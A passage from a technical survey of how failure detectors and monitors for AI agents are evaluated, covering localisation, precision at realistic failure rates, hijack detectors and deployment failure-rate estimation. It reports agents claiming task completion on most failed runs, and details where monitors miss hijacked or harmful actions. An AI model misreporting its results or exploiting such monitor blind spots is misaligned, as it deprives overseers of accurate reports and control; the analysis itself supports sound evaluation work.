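The other labels may still be correct despite these results. Many of the measurements used 16 restarts on each side of a step, which is too few to reliably detect small drops in the chance of success. An agent may also make the same mistake on nearly every attempt at a task. Its chance of success is then already low before the mistake and hardly changes afterwards, but a developer would still want to fix the mistake.

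The measured chance of success is a better guide than judges' labels for deciding when to abandon a run and start again. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting at the point chosen from their measurements would raise expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the point the judges labeled lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

The agent passed 77 of 150 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. For this experiment, Shen and colleagues selected failed runs only from the 21 tasks with two to six passes, because the chance of success can't fall much on a task that the agent almost never passes. Those tasks produced 84 failed runs, about a fifth of all failed runs.

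### From all runs to located failures

LongRCA Bench supplies only runs that have already failed. In deployment, a person or a *failure detector*, such as a judge model that reviews finished runs, has to find them first. Suppose 5% of runs fail, the detector flags 80% of the failed runs (its *sensitivity*), and a localisation method finds the right step in 24% of the failures it receives. For 1,000 runs:

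| Stage | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 1,000 × 0.05 | 50 |
| Failed and flagged | 50 × 0.80 | 40 |
| Failed, flagged and correctly located | 40 × 0.24 | about 10 |

The whole procedure finds the right step in about a fifth of the failures, and the developer also has to deal with any false alarms.

This calculation assumes that localisation works as well on flagged failures as on all failures. If the method can locate 24% of all 50 failures, it can locate 12. All 12 might be among the 40 flagged runs, for instance because obvious errors are easier both to detect and to locate. Or the 12 might include all ten failures that the detector missed, which would leave only two. The number of failures both detected and located could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 12, and the evaluator has to measure both stages on the same runs to find it.

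### Localisation over detected faults and over all faults

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured both on a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent produced 100 correct runs, and Mohammadi made 300 faulty ones, each by changing one step of a correct run. In one kind of fault, the agent issues a refund without first checking whether the customer is eligible. Because Mohammadi chose each change, the location of every fault is known without human annotation.

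| Judge | Faults detected, of 300 | Right step, among detected faults | Right step, among all 300 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules | 200 | 100% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check each step | 257 | 84.4% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check each step | 297 | 74.7% | 74.0% |

The ranking over detected faults is the reverse of the ranking over all faults. The rules locate every fault they detect, but they miss 100 others. Llama appears best over all faults, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs. Neither localisation rate reflects these false alarms, because both exclude correct runs.

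Most of Qwen's localisation errors come from how the benchmark scores early stops. When the agent stops too soon, the benchmark places the fault at the agent's last step. In 34 cases, Qwen's answer was a step outside the recorded run, where the missing action would have been. Counting those answers as correct would raise its localisation rate to 97.7% of detected faults and 83.7% of all faults. For the other five kinds of fault, Qwen located all 209 faults it detected.

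Detection rates on faulty runs can also be misleading without the rates on matching correct runs for comparison. Mohammadi tested a judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply. In four of the six kinds of fault, the reply was identical to that of the correct run, so the judge had no evidence of the fault. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so subtracting that rate gives zero.

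Artificial faults may also be easier to detect than natural ones. When a model operated the support desk in 60 runs, automatic checks identified 13 failures, all early stops. Qwen detected 6 of these 13 (46%) and 44 of the 50 artificial early stops (88%). The sample is small, but seven of the 13 runs ended with a reply that looked like a resolution, and none of the artificial early stops did.

### Catching failures before, during and after a run

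The evidence available to a detector depends on when it has to act. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has separate tests for each stage. For failure prediction, it uses AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. For permissions, it uses F1, which combines the share of unneeded permissions that a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

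| Stage | What qualifies | What the method must do | Best result | Simple reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,187 agent configurations | Find permissions the task doesn't need | F1 of 0.695 | 0.601, by flagging every permission |
| During | 376 coding runs and 660 customer-service runs, passed and failed | Predict failure from part of the run | AUC of 0.818 (coding) and 0.645 (service), averaged over four points in the run | About 0.5, by guessing |
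| After | The same runs | Tell whether the finished run failed | Stable AUC of 0.828 (coding), 0.665 (service) | About 0.5, by guessing |
| After | 126 failed runs | Name the failing step | 45.2% correct | 11.9%, by guessing |

These scores can't show which stage is best for catching failures, because the cases and measures differ. The test before a run doesn't measure failures, since an unnecessary permission is a risk that may never cause harm. In one of the six sources of configurations, the labels could also be predicted from the order of the permissions: a rule that kept the first and flagged all the others scored perfectly.

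The tests during and after a run can be compared directly because they use the same runs and labels. One method had an AUC of 0.742 after a quarter of each coding run and 0.804 at the end, so most of the evidence it could use was available early. On the customer-service runs, no method reached an AUC of 0.70 at any point.

The early result may be too optimistic. Failed coding runs were usually shorter, so a quarter of a failed run usually contained fewer steps. The length of that first quarter could therefore be used to infer the run's total length, which wouldn't be possible in live monitoring. Zhao and colleagues found that a flexible model based only on run size reached about 0.794 after a quarter of the run, and they warn against interpreting this stage as a fixed-time alarm.

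The last test uses only failed runs because a successful run has no failing step to name. The 45.2% result therefore doesn't show what GPT-5.5 would do with a successful run. Shen and colleagues included ten successful runs without telling their judges. GPT-5.5 reported a mistake in four of them and GPT-6 Astra in eight.

### How often agents recover after an error

A recovery rate is how often the agent still succeeds in runs that contain an error. It can't be calculated from failed runs alone, because they exclude every run in which the agent fully recovered.

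Suppose one agent encounters a tool error in 200 runs and recovers in 180, while another encounters one in 40 runs and recovers in 20. Their recovery rates are 90% and 50%, but each has 20 failed runs with an unrecovered tool error. ThinkingBox's tool-usage share likewise measures how common unrecovered tool problems are among failures, so it can't show how often agents overcome them.

A figure from PlanBench-XL, a test of planning with tools, could cause the same confusion. The website Live in the Future reports that 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures were "irrecoverable drift", in which the agent made progress and then permanently lost its way. This percentage excludes successful runs, so it isn't the share of errors from which GPT-5.4 fails to recover. The website also reports that GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% to around 30% when the benchmark blocked some routes to a solution. This drop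 is better evidence of how well the agent copes with obstacles, because both accuracy figures include successes and failures.

Shen and colleagues found a clear rise in the chance of success, a sign of partial recovery, on only 2 of their curves. But they measured only failed runs, which excluded any run in which the agent recovered completely.

Restarts like those used by Shen and colleagues could also measure an error's effect more directly. An evaluator could take runs with a particular kind of error, whatever their outcome, restart the agent from just after the error, and count how often it succeeds. Comparing these with restarts from just before the error would show how much of the failure rate is due to the error rather than the task's difficulty. This needs far fewer restarts than a full curve, which took Shen and colleagues an average of 331 per failed run.

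## Detector precision at the deployment failure rate

A detector's *precision* is the share of the runs it flags that failed. It determines how many false alarms a reviewer has to check for each real failure. Precision depends partly on *prevalence*, the share of all runs the detector reviews that failed. Test sets often contain a much higher share of failures than a deployed agent produces, so a detector that is precise in a test may produce mostly false alarms in use.

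### Precision from counts

In the earlier localisation example, 50 of 1,000 runs failed, and the detector, with a sensitivity of 80%, flagged 40 of them. If its *false-positive rate*, the share of sound runs that it flags, is 10%, it also flags 95 of the 950 sound runs.

| | Failed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

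The precision is 40/135, or 29.6%. About seven in ten flags are false alarms, although the detector correctly classifies 80% of the failed runs and 90% of the sound ones.

In general, let π be the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Then

precision = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f].

The next table applies the formula to the same detector at other failure rates.

| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per failure caught |
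|---|---|---|
| 87% | 98.2% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 88.9% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 29.6% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 7.5% | 12.4 |

When failures are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision more than catching additional failures does. If 5% of runs fail, a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate would reach 34.5% precision if its sensitivity rose to 100%, and 45.7% if its false-positive rate were halved instead. If 1% of runs fail and sensitivity stays at 80%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of all flags to be correct.

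### The base-rate fallacy

Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right for 99% of both sick and healthy people. A person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Assuming that the chance is 99% is called the *base-rate fallacy*, because it ignores how common the disease is.

*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to software that monitors computer systems for break-ins. Beznosov's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012) reproduce the calculation, in which a site logs a million records a day and 20 of them belong to two intrusions. Even if the software detects every intrusive record, its false-positive rate has to be about one in 100,000 for about 66% of the alarms to be real. At that rate, lowering the sensitivity to 70% reduces precision only to about 58%. Axelsson concluded that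 the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection.

### A test set in which 87% of runs failed

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested failure detectors on agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. Their main detector needs no examples of failure. It measures how much a run differs from known successful runs in its text, its tool errors and the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it works). It flags a run if the combined difference exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that only a chosen share of the successful runs would exceed it.

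In the pooled data for this test, 144 of 165 runs failed, and precision was 96% to 99% at every reported threshold. But flagging every run would give a precision of 87%. It would also give an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.93, higher than the best detector's 0.87.

Naagarajan and Streif warn that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates. They recomputed the combined detector's precision for two such rates.

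| Successful runs flagged | Sensitivity | Precision in the test set | Precision at 5% prevalence | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57.6% | 98.8% | 38% | 10% |
| 10% | 63.2% | 97.8% | 25% | 6% |

They recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review, not to replace the review. Even the recomputed figures are uncertain, because the data contain only 21 successful runs, of which the two thresholds flag one and two, respectively.

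Precision can be misleading when most runs fail, as in their larger data set, where 596 of 660 runs failed. A judge model, Mistral-Small-24B, scored each run from 0 to 100 for failure. It gave 640 runs a score of 100, including all 64 successful ones. If a score of 100 counts as a flag, precision is 90% and sensitivity is 97%. But the false-positive rate is 100%, so if only 5% of runs failed, precision would be 4.8%, slightly worse than choosing runs at random.

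### Detectors of hijacked agents

A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in content it reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise anomalous agents. In test sets that also included normal runs, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share to see how precision would change.

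Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors on 831 hijacked runs and 825 sound ones from AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark. They calculated what the results would be if only 1% to 10% of runs were hijacked. The table gives each detector's AUC and its *average precision*, the mean of its precision at all thresholds, weighted by the increase in sensitivity at each one.

| Detector | AUC | Average precision at 1% | At 2% | At 10% | Precision of its flags at 2% | Flags per 1,000 runs at 2% |
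|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.156 | 0.232 | 0.523 | 7.6% | 203 |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.265 | 0.382 | 0.699 | 23.8% | 58 |
| Word statistics of the full text | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.984 | 0.996 | 100% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.338 | 7.3% | 233 |
| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.102 | 2.0% | n/a |

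The logistic regression has an AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of runs were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every hijacked run it caught. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. Its precision would be about as low.

Abbasi and colleagues attribute the apparent success of word statistics in detecting hijacked runs to how AgentDrift was generated. For instance, the word "2026" occurs in 74% of the ordinary sound runs used for training and in 5% of the hijacked ones. A detector can use that difference without learning anything about how hijacked agents behave.

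Precision also depends on which sound runs the test includes. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary sound runs and 38.7% of "hard negatives", sound runs that are difficult to tell from hijacked ones. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 11.7% if all sound runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The 7.6% in the table is for a mix in which 27% of the sound runs are hard negatives.

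### One false alarm among 16 successful runs

In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) tested a detector for a warning sign in coding agents. The detector is a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that looks for places where the agent acknowledges a conflict in its reasoning and then proceeds without resolving it. In one example, the agent notes that its statistical model violates a constraint in the task, then mechanically reverses the connections that violate it without investigating why they arose.

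Pandya and colleagues applied the detector to 44 Terminal-Bench runs by a Qwen agent.

| | Failed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 15 | 28 |
| Total | 28 | 16 | 44 |

The precision is 15/16, or 94%, but 64% of these runs failed. The sensitivity is 15/28, or 53.6%, and the false-positive rate is 1/16, or 6.25%. At 5% prevalence, the precision would be

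(0.05 × 0.536) / (0.05 × 0.536 + 0.95 × 0.0625) = 31%.

This estimate depends heavily on a single flagged success. If the detector hadn't flagged that run, its estimated precision would be 100% at any prevalence. If it had flagged one more successful run, the estimate at 5% prevalence would be 18%.

The false-positive rate of 1 in 16 has an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.16% to 30.2%. With the sensitivity held at 53.6%, the precision at 5% prevalence could be anywhere from 9% to 95%. Uncertainty about the sensitivity matters much less. Its interval is roughly 34% to 72%, which would give a precision of 22% to 38% with the false-positive rate held at 6.25%.

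An evaluator mainly needs more successful runs to narrow the range. Even with no false alarms, it takes 299 successful runs to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1%. A benchmark chosen to produce many failures is a poor source of successful runs.

Three of the 15 flagged failures also appear as examples in the detector's instructions. Pandya and colleagues repeated their analysis without them. The detector then flags 12 of the remaining 25 failures, and its precision at 5% prevalence would be 29%, so these examples have little effect on the estimate.

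### When sensitivity and false-positive rate change

These recalculations change only the prevalence. They assume the detector will flag the same share of failed runs and the same share of sound runs in deployment as in the test. This is reasonable if the deployed runs are of the same kinds as the test runs, in different proportions, but often they aren't.

Suppose failures in deployment are milder than those in the test, and the sensitivity of the detector in the first example falls from 80% to 40%. At 5% prevalence, its precision falls from 29.6% to 17.4%. Precision falls by the same amount if sensitivity stays at 80% but unfamiliar tasks double the false-positive rate to 20%. With the lower sensitivity, the detector misses 30 of the 50 failures instead of 10, while with the higher false-positive rate, it raises 190 false alarms instead of 95.

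Naagarajan and Streif's data include runs in which the agent gives up early or receives tool errors, which are relatively easy to detect. The detector based on internal activations had an AUC of 0.787 on the larger data set with all failures, but 0.624 when they kept only failures without tool errors.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar gap for a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by its coding agent. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data, but 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so the gap isn't due only to one set being synthetic. Still, the synthetic miss rate would be a poor forecast of the real one.

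A better agent can also change what successful runs look like. If long runs usually fail in the test, a detector may learn to flag them, and it will then raise false alarms when a new agent starts to complete the long tasks. The link between length and failure can also vary by type of task. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones on airline tasks and slightly shorter on retail tasks.

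Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some tools from their detectors to simulate tools that had not appeared in training. With every name hidden, the false-positive rate of the neural network rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. If 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision would then be 2.7% even if it caught all of them. The neural network ranked runs better than the logistic regression when all tools were familiar, but worse once about half of the tool calls used unfamiliar ones.

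Training the network with some tool names randomly hidden largely fixed the false alarms, keeping their rate between 5.3% and 7.0%. The ranking still got worse when all names were hidden, with the AUC falling from 0.943 to 0.794.

Abbasi and colleagues trained the detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models. The detectors performed about as well as chance, with AUCs between 0.473 and 0.520. The logistic regression flagged 22.4% of sound runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so its precision would roughly equal the prevalence of hijacked runs. Detectors trained on other AgentDojo tasks reached AUCs of 0.741 to 0.996, so hijacked runs in this benchmark can be recognised.

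AlignmentCheck wasn't trained on either benchmark and ranked AgentDojo runs well, but its precision still differed between the two. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the underlying model and a prevalence of 2%, precision would be 32.0% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift, mainly because it flagged 3.8% of sound runs on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift.

Pandya and colleagues also tried their detector on 43 runs by a Gemma agent, where it flagged 9 of 26 failures and 3 of 17 successes. At a 5% failure rate, its precision would be 9%, compared with 31% for the Qwen agent. This is partly because 13 Gemma runs contained no written reasoning for the detector to read. The samples are too small to estimate how much the true false-positive rates differ.

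A detector's performance can also depend on which model simulates the customer. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open-weight model in that role, the AUC of their text-based detector fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the AUC of their detector based on internal activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810. An evaluation with simulated users may therefore poorly predict how well a text-based detector will work with real users.

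An evaluator can partly correct for such changes by resetting the threshold on recent runs, but the result depends on which runs are used. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of failure monitors for robots, a monitor that updated its threshold only after successful runs raised false alarms in 8.2% of successes and caught 94.1% of failures in one set of tasks. When it updated after every run, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but it caught only 29.4% of failures because the threshold had adapted to the failures it was supposed to detect. Even when the monitor updated only after successes, false alarms rose to between 19% and 37% under the most severe combined changes in conditions.

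A deployer can check precision directly by reviewing a random sample of flagged runs. Sensitivity and prevalence are harder to measure because both require finding failures among the runs that the detector didn't flag.

### AUC, average precision and alert budgets

A detector usually gives each run a score and flags those above a threshold the evaluator chooses. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and AUC is the area under it. Sensitivity is calculated only from failed runs and the false-positive rate only from sound runs, so AUC doesn't change with the failure rate. AUC is useful for comparing how well detectors rank the same runs, but it doesn't show what fraction of flags will be correct.

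AUC also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose detector X ranks half of the failures above every sound run and places the other half at random among the sound runs. Detector Y places every failure at random among the top-scoring half of sound runs. Both have an AUC of 0.75. If the deployer can accept a false-positive rate of only 1%, X catches 50.5% of failures and Y catches 2%. If 5% of runs are failures, precision at that threshold is 73% for X and 10% for Y.

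*CURA* (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer. A monitor based on the agent's behaviour caught more failures than a simple limit on run length at the same false-alarm budget, even where the two were similarly good at separating finished runs.

Average precision gives more weight to the highest-scoring runs, which a reviewer would see first. But it changes with the failure rate, so values from test sets with different failure rates aren't comparable until the evaluator recalculates them for the same rate. Random scores have an average precision roughly equal to the failure rate, so 0.23 is poor if half the runs fail and much better than chance if 2% do. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting average precision alongside AUC and precision at a fixed threshold.

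Reweighting the results for a lower failure rate is better than discarding failed runs until few remain. When Abbasi and colleagues discarded runs in an earlier version of their study, the confidence interval for the logistic regression was almost two and a half times as wide.

An *alert budget* is based on how many flags the deployer can handle. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) expresses this as choosing the threshold that catches the most failures while keeping the false-positive rate at or below a limit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) likewise argues that review capacity, not a target precision, should set the limit. It cites earlier work in which people could review only 2% of runs.

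A budget for false alarms is almost the same as a budget for all flags when failures are very rare, but not when they are more common. If 5% of runs fail and reviewers can examine 2% of runs, they will see at most 40% of the failures, even with a perfect detector. The evaluator therefore needs to say whether the budget covers all flags or only false alarms.

Some detectors can't meet a strict limit on false positives at any useful threshold. A judge model that gives its highest score to 5% of sound runs can't flag anything without flagging those runs too. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls this a saturation floor. In an extreme case, the Mistral judge gave its highest score to every successful run.

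A small set of successful runs also limits how strict a threshold can be. Suppose an evaluator has five successful runs and sets the threshold at their highest score. A new successful run from the same population has a one-in-six chance of exceeding it, so the expected false-positive rate is about 17%. With this method, an expected rate of 10% requires nine successful runs, and 1% requires 99.

The alarm budget must also specify what the detector examines. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of industrial plants, considers a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, so a false-positive rate of 1% means about 29 false alarms a day. If a detector checks each of an agent's 30 steps, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, it will flag 26% of sound runs at least once.

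A detector can also meet an overall limit on false positives while its false-positive rate varies widely between groups. If half of the sound runs are travel tasks with a rate of 1% and half are insurance tasks with a rate of 9%, the average is 5%, but the insurance team has to check nine times as many false alarms as the travel team.

### When low precision is acceptable

A precision of 30% may be good enough if reviews are cheap and missed failures are expensive. In the first example, checking all 135 flagged runs at $5 each would cost $675 and find 40 failures, or about $17 per failure. Checking all 1,000 runs would cost $5,000 and find 50, or $100 per failure. Checking 135 runs chosen at random would find only about seven failures.

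If catching a failure saves b dollars and a review costs c, reviewing a flagged run is worthwhile on average when precision exceeds c/b. At a precision of 7.5%, a $5 review pays for itself on average if catching a failure saves more than about $67. This assumes the reviewer recognises the failure and can still do something about it.

Whether to lower a threshold depends on the precision of the additional flags, not the average precision of all flags. At 5% prevalence, Naagarajan and Streif's stricter threshold would catch about 29 failures per 1,000 runs and raise 48 false alarms. The looser one would catch 32 and raise 95, so a reviewer would check about 18 more runs for each additional failure found. The looser threshold's overall precision of 25%, or about four runs checked per failure, greatly understates this extra work.

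Low precision is also less of a problem when false alarms are easy to recover from. Anthropic's action classifier first applies a quick filter that flags 8.5% of harmless actions, then examines only the flagged actions more carefully. The final false-positive rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, precision would be about 1% after the first stage and 17% after the second. However, the second stage raises the share of dangerous actions that the classifier misses from 6.6% to 17%.

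Most blocks would still be false alarms under this assumption, but the agent can usually find another way to proceed. If every false alarm ended the session, about 55% of sessions with 200 harmless checked actions would end early. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a version that returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Even fairly high precision may not be enough when an alarm triggers a disruptive intervention. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates a monitor that resets a robot when it predicts failure. In one setting, 13.7% of attempts failed and the monitor caught 87.9% of them, with a false-positive rate of 7.25%. This implies a precision of about 66%. But the resets would be worthwhile only if the false-positive rate were 1.01% or lower, which implies a precision of at least about 93%. One reason is that the alarms came late,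 on average at step 133 of a 220-step failure.

Reviewers may also become less careful if most flags are false. Axelsson believed that security staff would then learn to ignore alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate them all. Anthropic reports that users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts and that people stop paying close attention over time. A deployer therefore can't assume that reviewers will recognise every real failure among the flags, and should measure what share they recognise.

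Ignoring the detector can be worse than checking its false alarms. In *CURA*, the agent claimed to have completed the task at the end of 64 of 71 failed runs, so a user who relied on its report would have missed most of the failures. Even a detector with many false alarms may be useful there if it flags failed runs at a higher rate than sound ones and someone has time to check the flagged runs.

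## Estimating how often deployed agents fail

A detector's precision depends on how often the deployed agent fails, and developers usually don't know that rate. They can more easily get the agent's failure rate on a benchmark or the share of deployed runs that a detector flags, but neither figure measures how often the agent fails in deployment.

Benchmark designers often choose tasks because they are hard. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter for a chat model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. One of OpenAI's safety tests uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The table compares the test's results with rates in ChatGPT traffic.

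| Kind of disallowed content | Failures per 100,000 responses, selected prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses, production |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21,000 | 63 |
| Violence | 16,900 | 14 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 110 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0 | 11 |

Multiplying the test figures by a single factor would not give the production figures, because violence was 2.5 times as common as sexual content in the test but only an eighth as common in production.

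A raw flag rate depends on the detector as well as the agent. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The judge model flagged a suspected bug in 125 of 220 simulated conversations (57%), while the automated quality gate failed none of them.

### Turns, sessions, users and actions

The developer must first decide which population the rate describes. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, studied a business-analysis agent that their own team operates. The data cover 8,537 turns (a user's message and the agent's response) in 4,393 sessions by 1,136 users. The same failures affected 3.6% of turns, 5.6% of sessions and 10.3% of users. A developer deciding how many customers to contact needs the rate for users, while someone estimating the cost of repeating failed work needs the rate for turns or sessions.

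The population should also exclude traffic that doesn't come from ordinary use. Ren and Ahn removed 16.1% of the raw turns, which came from an internal test account or from clicks on suggested prompts. Those clicks often returned stored reports, so only 0.2% of the long reports failed to complete, compared with 7.9% in real traffic. Including the clicks would have made the agent look more reliable.

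Sometimes the developer can observe only single actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies use its models. Anthropic can't reliably link these calls into sessions. A language model judged 0.8% of them to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure measures risk, not how many of the calls were mistakes.

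Sampling by action also gives more weight to long sessions. Suppose 90 sessions have 10 calls each and fail 5% of the time, while 10 sessions have 100 calls each and fail 30% of the time. The failure rate over sessions is 7.5%. But the long sessions account for 1,000 of the 1,900 calls, so 18.2% of randomly chosen calls come from failed sessions.

The number of sessions can also differ considerably from the number of users. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent from about 235,000 people. If 1,000 of those sessions had failed, that would be 0.25% of sessions, but up to 0.43% of people could have had a failed session.

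### Abandoned sessions

Users often leave without saying whether the agent did what they wanted. Suppose 800 of 1,000 sessions have a known outcome and 40 of those fail, while users abandon the other 200. The failure rate is 5% over sessions with a known outcome, but it could be anything from 4% to 24% over all sessions.

Ren and Ahn argue that unseen outcomes can't count as successes, because users tend to be the first to leave when the agent has failed them without a visible error. They look for evidence in users' next sessions, which repeated the request in 38.6% of cases after a failure and 6.4% after a success. A repeated request therefore suggests that the earlier session failed, but most failures aren't followed by one.

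Return visits are a misleading sign of satisfaction. Users returned within a week after 79.1% of failures and 60.4% of successes, perhaps because many were trying again. An interruption doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has failed, either. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent interrupted about 9% of turns and new users 5%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary, whereas new users more often approve each action beforehand.

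Some outcomes remain unknown even with this evidence. In Ren and Ahn's data, 63.4% of sessions had a single turn, and users didn't return after 28.5% of those. So about 18% of all sessions had neither further turns nor a later visit that could show whether the agent had failed.

### Reviewing a random sample

The simplest estimate of the failure rate is the share of failures in a random sample of deployed runs. If reviewers find 15 failures in 300 runs, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 8%. Every run in the chosen population must have the same chance of selection, including runs that crashed or that users abandoned.

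If reviewers find no failures in 300 runs, the formula used earlier for agents with no observed violations gives an upper 95% limit of just under 1% on the failure rate. The limit is approximately three divided by the number of runs reviewed. An agent with 100,000 runs a month could still fail in about 1,000 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 reviewed runs without a failure.

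These limits assume that reviewers recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, the upper limit for 300 runs is about 2%. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently review the same 80 simulated conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. The estimated defect rate would therefore have been 18.8% or 11.3%, depending on the reviewer.

The intervals also assume that runs are independent, but runs by the same user often resemble one another. Ren and Ahn randomly divided their users into two halves 4,000 times and each time tested for a difference in failure rates, treating every turn as independent. The test reported a difference in 36% of the splits, although there was no real one. When they grouped turns by user and recalibrated the threshold, the figure fell to 0.9%. Reviewing 300 runs from 20 users is therefore less informative than reviewing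 300 runs from 300 users.

### Correcting a flag rate

Random review is slow when failures are rare. A developer who knows a detector's error rates can instead correct the share of runs it flags. Let q be that share, π the prevalence of failure, s the sensitivity and c the *specificity*, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The flags consist of failures caught and sound runs wrongly flagged:

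q = πs + (1 − π)(1 − c).

Solving for π gives

π = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula for judge models and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

In the earlier example, the detector flagged 13.5% of runs, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The corrected prevalence is 0.035/0.70, or 5%. The result depends much more on the specificity than on the sensitivity.

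| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated prevalence at a 13.5% flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 5.0% |
| 70% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 4.4% |
| 80% | 92% | 7.6% |
| 80% | 88% | 2.2% |
| 80% | 85% | −2.3% |

A corrected failure rate is negative when the detector flags fewer runs than its assumed false-positive rate would produce if every run were sound. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which measured how often models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, which keeps them within the possible range, but such a zero isn't evidence that failures are absent.

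The correction can also require more labelled runs than it saves. If the 90% specificity was measured on 100 sound runs, uncertainty about the specificity alone gives the 5% estimate a 95% interval from below zero to about 13%. Narrowing that interval to plus or minus one percentage point would take about 6,400 sound runs. A developer who found them by reviewing 6,700 random deployed runs could estimate the prevalence directly from those labels, to within about half a percentage point.

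The method is therefore most useful when the developer can reuse the labelled runs, for example to monitor an agent every week. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the same labels can in principle serve for several models if the judge's error rates don't change. But those rates can change greatly with new tools or tasks, as the tests of hijack detectors showed.

According to the paper, the correction becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small, because the detector then flags failed and sound runs almost equally often and its flag rate provides little information about prevalence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to choose the labelled examples to make the interval narrower.

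### When a detector flags nothing

When the flag rate is zero, the formula can't give a positive prevalence, even if the agent often fails. Zhang and colleagues encountered this in a batch of 100 simulated conversations, where the quality gate failed none but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations.

The gate missed these defects because the developers had set it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. It didn't use the judge model's scores. The 23 defects don't imply a failure rate of 23%, because one conversation can contain several defects and the test conversations included an unusually large share of difficult situations.

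Zhang and colleagues calculate that a flag rate of 10% could imply a true failure rate between 29% and 56%. They describe the calculation as illustrative. It uses an assumed specificity and takes the sensitivity from the share of recurring defect patterns that the gate caught, which may differ from the share of individual failures it caught.

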